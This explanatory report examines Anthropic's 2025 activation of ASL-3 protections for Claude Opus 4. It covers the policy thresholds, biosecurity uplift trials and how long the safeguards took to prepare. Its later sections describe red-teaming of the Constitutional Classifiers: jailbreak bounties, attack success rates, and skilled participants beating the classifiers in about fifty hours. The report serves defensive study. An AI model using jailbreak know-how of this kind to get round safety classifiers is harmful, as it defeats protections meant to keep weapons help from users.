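# Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 activation: preparation time, release timing and what it implies for research automation triggers

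## What did Anthropic activate in May 2025, and what did its policy require?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, released two models under different levels of protection. Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of the two, launched under the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, the baseline that had covered every earlier Claude model. Claude Opus 4 launched under the ASL-3 Standard, which has stricter protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's safeguards. Both standards come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023.

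The launch was otherwise an ordinary commercial one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) is mostly about coding performance and mentions ASL-3 once, near the end. Paying subscribers got both models, free users got only Sonnet 4, and developers could use both through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the two models, explains why only Opus 4 launched under ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it still could for Sonnet 4. It called the stricter launch a "precautionary, provisional action". When it announced the activation, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing cleared Opus 4.

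### If-then commitments and capability thresholds

The RSP is an if-then commitment, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky's example is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can accept the same rule, because it requires little beyond testing until a model has the capability.

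Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) governed the release of Opus 4. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance. If a model reaches one, it needs stronger safeguards than the current ones, as set out in an ASL Standard, a group of technical and operational safeguards. Until October 2024 Anthropic also used the ASL label for models themselves, and people still speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model". Under version 2.2 the label refers to the safeguards Anthropic applies to a model rather than to the model's abilities.

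The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for instance) in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". This full definition is from the policy's appendix. The summary table in the main text uses "create/obtain and deploy", which seems stricter because the model would have to help at both stages.

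To apply the definition, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a list of the specific weapons capabilities that would call for stronger protections, but treats the list as sensitive, so outsiders cannot determine the exact threshold from the published definition.

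The CBRN-3 threshold requires both halves of the ASL-3 Standard, the protections against misuse and the protections against theft. Other thresholds can require only one half. AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds for AI that automates AI research, requires the protections against theft and a written case about the risks of misaligned models.

### What happens when Anthropic cannot rule a threshold out

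Version 2.2 of the policy requires Anthropic to show that a model is safe enough for the baseline standard. Anthropic must run full testing when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested, which means a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains. It must then map the plausible routes to harm and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills. It must also show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw out those skills, even from versions without safety training, and forecast how far the results might rise before the next round of testing. Under the policy, Anthropic aims to finish all this in about a month.

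If the evidence falls short, Anthropic "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This clause was the basis for the precautionary activation. Anthropic's announcement said the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than the company is sure it needs. Version 2.2 did leave Anthropic free to prepare ASL-3 early and apply it to any model, but it also required Anthropic not to launch Opus 4 under ASL-2 once it could not clear the model. According to a footnote, there could be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the developer still cannot exclude the risk to its own satisfaction.

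When Anthropic moves a model up to ASL-3, it must also check that the model does not need ASL-4, by repeating the same kind of assessment against the higher thresholds. For weapons, the threshold is CBRN-4, which a model would cross by raising a team's abilities from those of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly those of a world-class state programme. Anthropic ruled this out for Opus 4 before release. Version 2.2 of the policy defined the thresholds that would trigger ASL-4 but left the weapons safeguards for that level to a future update, so if Opus 4 had failed the check, Anthropic would have had no finished standard to move to.

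The policy also covers the case where a model needs ASL-3 and the protections are not ready:

- Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker to set up. The examples include blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model in one subject area, and keeping the weights on an isolated network.
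- If interim measures cannot contain the risk, the company must withdraw the model from use and substitute one below the threshold. Where the problem is security, it must delete the weights. Anthropic expected such steps to be rare.
- The company must not train models of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 protections against theft are in place. It monitors new models during training and pauses if one catches up with the model that triggered the requirement.

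Version 2.2 has no explicit rule that a late safeguard automatically postpones a launch, but its conditions for release can cause a delay. Anthropic may deploy a model only if the model is far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the ASL-4 check is complete. If Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards meet the standard, it must "restrict model deployment and further scaling". Interim measures may still allow it to release on time, but if they fail, it has to wait. This is softer than the general form Karnofsky described, in which delay is part of the commitment itself. A footnote adds that if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate.

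### The two halves of the ASL-3 Standard

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse. It requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and sets seven criteria for showing this. The measures activated in May 2025 were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across most questions in a domain. The main defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches the measures to the criteria, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a longer argument that they are sufficient.

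| Criterion | What Anthropic must show | Main measures in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A compelling map of the ways an attacker could cause catastrophe with the model | Consultation with weapons and biosecurity experts |
| Defence in depth | Several layers, each able to catch what slips past the others | Refusal training, classifiers, later review of traffic |
| Red-teaming | Trial attacks in which realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests of earlier and pre-release classifiers, rewards for reported jailbreaks |
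| Rapid remediation | Prompt discovery and repair of breaches | Retraining classifiers on variants of a known attack |
| Monitoring | Evidence, chosen in advance, that risk stays within the accepted range | Review of traffic, outside vendors watching for jailbreaks on sale |
| Trusted users | Rules for giving some users lighter safeguards, with other controls in their place | Vetting of organisations, continued monitoring |
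| Third-party environments | The same protection on partners' platforms | The same classifiers and access rules on every platform |

The criteria specify outcomes, not how to achieve them. For example, the red-teaming criterion sets no number of hours or pass mark, because Anthropic thought a sensible pass mark would depend on how good its monitoring and repair were.

The ASL-3 Security Standard is about theft. It asks that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and much of its content lies in the word "most". The attackers in scope are:

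- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, where they have no access to the systems that process weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

The policy's threat model excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks on unknown software flaws, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in the version of 14 May. The policy's justification for excluding the state programmes and non-state groups is that further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they can already do. The ASL-4 check therefore also matters to security, because there would be no good reason to exclude states if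 a model could substantially help a state weapons programme.

The Security Standard has four criteria. Anthropic must model the threats to its weights. It must follow recognised security frameworks covering access controls, the software supply chain and monitoring, work the company expected to occupy 5–10% of its staff. It must plan audits, including independent tests by expert attackers. And it must document that partners who host the model meet the same standard. At activation, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2% of its employees were in security and related roles. One control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which makes files as large as a model's weights hard to copy out unnoticed.

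### Release, internal use and further training

This kind of trigger can restrict a model's public release, the company's own use of the model, or the training of its successors. The two parts of ASL-3 affect these activities very differently.

Anthropic may publicly release a model at CBRN-3 only if its classifiers pass their tests and the controls on its weights are complete, or if interim measures make up for whatever is missing.

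Anthropic must meet the Security Standard to continue training a model, but it stated in a footnote that it need not meet the Deployment Standard. The reasoning is that a model still in training has no outside users who could misuse it, while someone could already steal its weights.

Internal use is the least restricted. The policy's definition of a deployment standard covers employees as well as customers, but since October 2024 Anthropic has required a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use, rather than the intensive red-teaming that a generally available system must pass. The Security Standard affects internal use indirectly, because employees can only run a model that the company is allowed to store.

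So if the classifiers had been late but the security controls ready, Anthropic could have withheld Opus 4 from customers while its researchers used it and kept training the next model. Late security controls would have hindered development more, since they could have stopped training.

### Who decides whether the policy has been followed

No regulator imposed these requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the 2025 version, describes the RSP as "our voluntary framework" in its opening line. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

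Anthropic also judged its own compliance. For Opus 4, one internal team tested the model and wrote a report, and a second internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on which standard the model needed and whether the safeguards met it. Version 2.2 required them to share such decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead, but they did not need either body's consent. The policy also committed Anthropic to a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures, and required it to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2.

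In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, still posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility.

Incentives are a bigger concern than missed deadlines. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes one of the justifications for the 2026 rewrite. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached one. In May 2025 the company did the opposite and accepted stricter rules while it was still unclear whether they were required. But this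 was a fairly easy test of its resolve. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had been able to put ASL-3 in place alone and "at reasonable costs", and warned that this might not hold at higher levels.

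## Why did Anthropic act before it knew the protections were needed?

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic had already decided to put stricter protections on its next top model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds to stay under ASL-2, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

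The tests behind this warning included two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. With only the internet, outside participants averaged 24% and Anthropic employees averaged 27%. With the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, outside participants averaged 50% and employees 57%, and one employee scored 91%. Overall, access to Claude raised scores about 2.1-fold, but nobody wrote a convincing plan free of critical failures. The model also scored 69.7% working alone on a long virology task. Anthropic treated a score below 50% on that task as ruling out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 80% as evidence that the model needed it.

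Anthropic later said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before its policy might require them, and because it expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to get started. Both reasons would hold even if the next model was harmless. The Opus 4 tests therefore probably mattered less for whether the model would launch with extra protections than for whether Anthropic could later remove them.

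### The Opus 4 tests

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test lacks something an attacker would need, so the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is much harder to run and typically involves trials with people. Most of the Opus 4 tests were rule-out tests. The published weapons tests all concern biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, and it does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological tests it runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

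For the new uplift trial, Anthropic used groups of 8–10 outside participants, who had up to two days to write their plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte staff graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants still made critical errors.

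Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic declined to clear the model because the result was too close to the limit.

This caution is easy to defend because the groups were small and the scores varied widely. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been above 2.8. The grading had also changed, and under Deloitte's updated rubric the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.

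However, this trial could not have produced an uplift of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This seems to correspond to the 80% average it had set for the assisted group in February, and the Opus 4 group was 17 points short of that.

The other biology tests gave mixed results:

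| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 0.50, rule in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
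| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of laboratory skill questions | Human level on all four | Approaching human level | Human level on three |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in line on one of the two virology tasks, where the scores allow for five attempts. On the knowledge questions it did no better than older models, although Anthropic considered the hand grading unreliable. Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in February and 18 in May. Anthropic could no longer learn much from the virology questions with images, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them.

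Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models, both with and without their safety training. They then judged in a written report, rather than by a numerical pass mark, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain steps toward acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

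The case for clearing Sonnet 4 was weaker than the split launch suggests. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. Its uplift trial used an earlier, probably less capable version. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. It relied on the overall pattern of results, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly behind Opus 4. Among the scores in the table, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell on different sides of an Anthropic threshold only on the first virology task.

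### Why the answer was "cannot rule out"

The policy required Anthropic to add the protections unless it could show that the model was safe without them. The Opus 4 results undermined the argument that the model was safe, but they did not show that it could significantly help someone build a weapon.

One reason is that Anthropic's trials assessed only written plans for a weapon. Anthropic described these text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (hands-on skill learned through practice). The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge is important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Anthropic used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from trial scores. It had derived its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 for a realistic trial, and applied them to the text-based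 trials to be conservative.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, acknowledged the uncertainty in an interview with TIME: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Time was also a constraint, because Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A weak model fails the quick tests, which is enough to show that it is below the threshold. A stronger model passes them, so the developer needs slower evidence, such as trials with people or laboratory experiments. This had begun to happen with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when complicated early results led to several extra rounds of argument between Anthropic's testing team and the internal team that reviews its work. Anthropic had still not finished assessing Opus 4 when it launched the model.

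### What Anthropic and others learned afterwards

In February 2026 Karnofsky, who had led the rewriting of the policy, wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In the more than nine months since the activation, the company had made a significant effort to find out, including a well-resourced randomised trial.

Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The quick tests have also become less useful, because passing one provides little information about a particular model when every new model passes. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems went from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect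 scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk benchmarks.

Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic named the randomised trial. The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came out on 18 February 2026, six days before the new policy. In an eight-week experiment between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols.

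The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Opus 4 was available from the first day, so this study is the closest thing to a direct public test of the May 2025 decision.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. But there were signs of a smaller effect elsewhere:

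- The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session.
- The AI group got further through the procedures, with higher completion on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from some hindrance to a lot of help.

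The top of that interval is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. Taken at face value, this suggests that Opus 4 did not need the stricter protections, at least based on how much it could help novices in a laboratory.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the trial's result. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, which was 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not measure the total uplift that Anthropic's thresholds refer to.

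Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their findings as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers. They consulted it on parts of the study's design, but it had no authority over the design.

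Work at a computer gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

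The measured uplift for novices was about 1.4 in a laboratory and about 4.2 at a desk. Anthropic's line for acceptable risk falls between the two. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap is only a rough indication. But it suggests that whether the protections were needed depends heavily on how much of a weapons effort is knowledge rather than manual skill, which was already one of Anthropic's main uncertainties in May 2025.

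The evidence from newer models points more strongly towards danger but does not quite settle the question. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview against the successor to CBRN-3, which covers only chemical and biological weapons, and still found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes that threshold. More than a dozen outside experts rated how much the model could help an attacker. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, which Anthropic considers a meaningful signal of capability at that level. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two virology tasks, both above the 0.80 line.

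A trial with PhD-level biologists gave less worrying results. The biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol. The trial was also noisy. Biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

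By September 2026 Anthropic had adopted a firmer working assumption. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, the company now treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Assuming a model has this ability is still weaker than demonstrating it in a trial, but Anthropic needs a demonstration less than it once did. It explained in April that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the safeguards for it are in place, because the overall risk then depends less on whether the model has crossed it.

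In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that the threat is not purely hypothetical. But CBRN-3 was about people with only basic training, and blocking these scientists does not show how much Claude would have helped them.

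### Did the precaution work as designed?

In one sense it clearly did. The policy had a rule for this situation, and the company followed it.

The timing of the later research also supports acting early. The laboratory trial started five weeks after the release of Opus 4, and its results came out almost nine months after that release. Anthropic released the next version, Opus 4.1, more than two weeks before the trial ended. A company that waited for this kind of evidence would be deciding about a model it had already replaced. Protecting Opus 4 unnecessarily would have meant some extra computing cost and some blocked legitimate requests, whereas waiting could have caused serious harm if the model was dangerous.

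However, the precaution was supposed to be provisional, and later testing neither confirmed the need for it nor gave Anthropic enough confidence to drop it. By the time there was laboratory evidence that might have supported a return to ASL-2, the company had more capable models to consider, so the decision was close to irreversible in practice. That may be fine for a measure with modest drawbacks, but it means the rule should be judged as a way of acting under uncertainty, since following it did not establish whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

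### Could the same trigger bind other companies?

Anthropic explained in 2026 that it had hoped to use the thresholds to prompt action beyond its own models. When it reached one, it would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It conceded that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

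The Opus 4 evidence would have been hard to apply to other developers. Anthropic kept some of its thresholds and results secret, the key trial had at most ten people in each group, and most other developers had no results to compare with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven companies, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. A regulator that wanted to set a limit on uplift would have had no figure for those six companies.

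OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first RSP, and Anthropic says some developers have since introduced classifiers for biological weapons. But the policies came well before the Opus 4 results, so they cannot have been a response to those results.

The objection that nobody can verify the trigger is strongest against a rule that applies only once someone has proved a model dangerous. A rule that requires the developer to show that risk is low would be easier to enforce, because an outside reviewer would only have to check the developer's argument. For Opus 4, that argument plainly failed, because an uplift of 2.53, so close to 2.8 and measured with so few people, does not show that risk is low. Reviewers could agree on this even if they disagreed about whether that uplift is dangerous.

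The drawback is that such a rule would apply to many models. Most leading models now pass the quick tests, so most developers would have to run slow and expensive trials or accept the safeguards, possibly for models that add little real risk. Governments would have to impose these requirements without proof of danger, and Karnofsky now thinks he overestimated policymakers' willingness to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe.

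*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic work with third parties on new evaluations for the higher weapons threshold, run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments. These steps would make the company's judgements easier to check. However, larger trials would probably take longer, and the trial of 153 novices was already too slow to inform the release it was most relevant to.

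## How long did the protections take to prepare?

Anthropic has never published the date it began building the ASL-3 protections, so outsiders can only estimate the lead time, which is the time from starting work on a safeguard to having it in operation. Anthropic activated the protections on 22 May 2025, and three known dates could serve as the starting point, giving very different estimates.

| Starting point | Date | Days to activation | What the count measures |
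|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first defines ASL-3 | 19 September 2023 | 611 | How long the company had known roughly what it would have to build |
| Anthropic publishes its safeguard plans | 15 October 2024 | 219 | The time from a public design to a working system |
| Anthropic decides to protect its next top model | After 24 February 2025 | At most 87 | The final push before launch |

The 611-day count starts with the first version of the RSP and probably overstates the time spent on most of the work. The policy set out what Anthropic would eventually need, but staff did not have to start on all of it at once. The requirements also changed when Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and amended the security standard eight days before activation. For at least one control, though, 611 days may be too short, because Anthropic discussed requiring a second person's approval for access to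 model weights in July 2023, two months before the policy existed.

Work on the protections began before the 219-day period. When Anthropic published its plans in October 2024, its teams were already building the protections against misuse, and many of the security measures were "already in place", though Anthropic did not say which ones.

The 87-day count starts with the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Anthropic made its decision at some point after that launch but has not given the date, so 87 days is a maximum. This count is the least informative about lead time, because the decision was about when to apply protections that Anthropic had already been developing for some time. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it had "already made significant progress towards ASL-3 readiness".

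A less precise date is more useful than these three. In May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, Anthropic reported that its security, alignment, and trust and safety teams had been focusing on ASL-3. It could already outline both halves of the standard, including classifiers to detect misuse and shared authorisation for access to weights. So the whole package took at least a year to prepare, and probably no more than 20 months.

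Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview in late 2024 that the company had made a lot of progress on both halves and expected to be ready "quite soon". He also said he would not be surprised if a model needed ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about half a year later. The public record does not show whether the last stage took longer than "quite soon" suggests, or whether the protections were close to ready and Anthropic had no model that needed them.

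### Building the classifiers

The Constitutional Classifiers have the best-documented history of any of the safeguards. In August 2024 Anthropic extended its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, to cover universal jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company was then working on "the next generation of our AI safeguarding systems", so work on the new safeguards had started more than nine months before activation.

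The method became public in January 2025, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic trains the classifiers. The company had first tested ordinary language models that it simply instructed to spot dangerous content. It then moved to models trained specifically for the task, which are cheaper to run and easier to correct when someone finds a weakness. The training works as follows:

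1. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
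3. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
4. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, adding a large stock of harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.

As the model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. During training, the classifier is penalized for wrong estimates at every token. At first the penalty is based on each estimate separately, but the researchers gradually shift to basing it on the highest estimate so far. This matches real use, where a single estimate above the limit ends the answer.

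This design shortens the time needed to prepare protections for new subjects. To cover a different kind of weapon, the team can rewrite the list and generate new training data without inventing a new method.

The bounty tested a prototype that the researchers had built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over what Anthropic described as two months. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

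Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. At the same level of detail as an unguarded model, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed at first because a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

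The researchers also measured what each part of the defence added, using a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Even a model with no safety training gave a successful answer only about 16% of the time.

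However, the prototype refused about 44% of requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too many for a commercial product. The researchers had chosen to put robustness first, and the result showed that they could block jailbreaks if they ignored the effect on legitimate users.

To make the system practical, they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the blocking limits and added more variety to the training data. They built the new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and tested a chemical weapons version on automatically generated jailbreaks. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. The computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

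These figures make the problem look closer to solved than it was. The 0.38-point rise was for chemical weapons alone. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's original list, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. More importantly, people had spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical prototype, but the results for the practical version came from automated tests.

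A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 provided some of the missing evidence. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 researchers, more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in rewards for four teams. Anthropic gives 339 as the number who got past the first question, and reports that four of them got answers to all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33.

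So skilled people could beat the classifiers in about a week. Anthropic argued that the classifiers were still worth using because few attackers could do this, successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give, and the company could fix weaknesses quickly.

### From research system to product

Just over three months passed between the end of the challenge and the launch of Claude Opus 4. In that time, Anthropic had to turn a research system that blocked chemical weapons content into a commercial one that blocked biological weapons content, the only subject the classifiers covered at launch. The production classifiers were also smaller than the earlier ones, and Anthropic had set a stricter limit on wrongful refusals. It acknowledged that both changes might make the system easier to jailbreak.

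In Anthropic's automated tests, the prototype blocked 93.1% of a set of effective attacks from the earlier bounty, while the version Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 98.3%. This was progress, because the new version was also far less disruptive to ordinary users. But the attacks were aimed at an earlier system, and people trying to break the new one would adapt.

Anthropic therefore ran another bounty before launch, using the new classifiers to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) gave the closing date as 18 May, four days before the release of Opus 4. On launch day the company replaced it with a bounty on Opus 4. Because the classifiers are separate from the model they protect, Anthropic could test them on an older model and do much of the preparation while it was still developing Opus 4.

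Fitting the classifiers into Anthropic's products was a separate job from training them, and it involved far more people. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, later described what it took:

- Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude, keep those systems fast and cheap, and change them whenever the classifiers changed.
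- Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers should get exemptions.
- The company had to make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms followed the same rules and ran the same classifiers.

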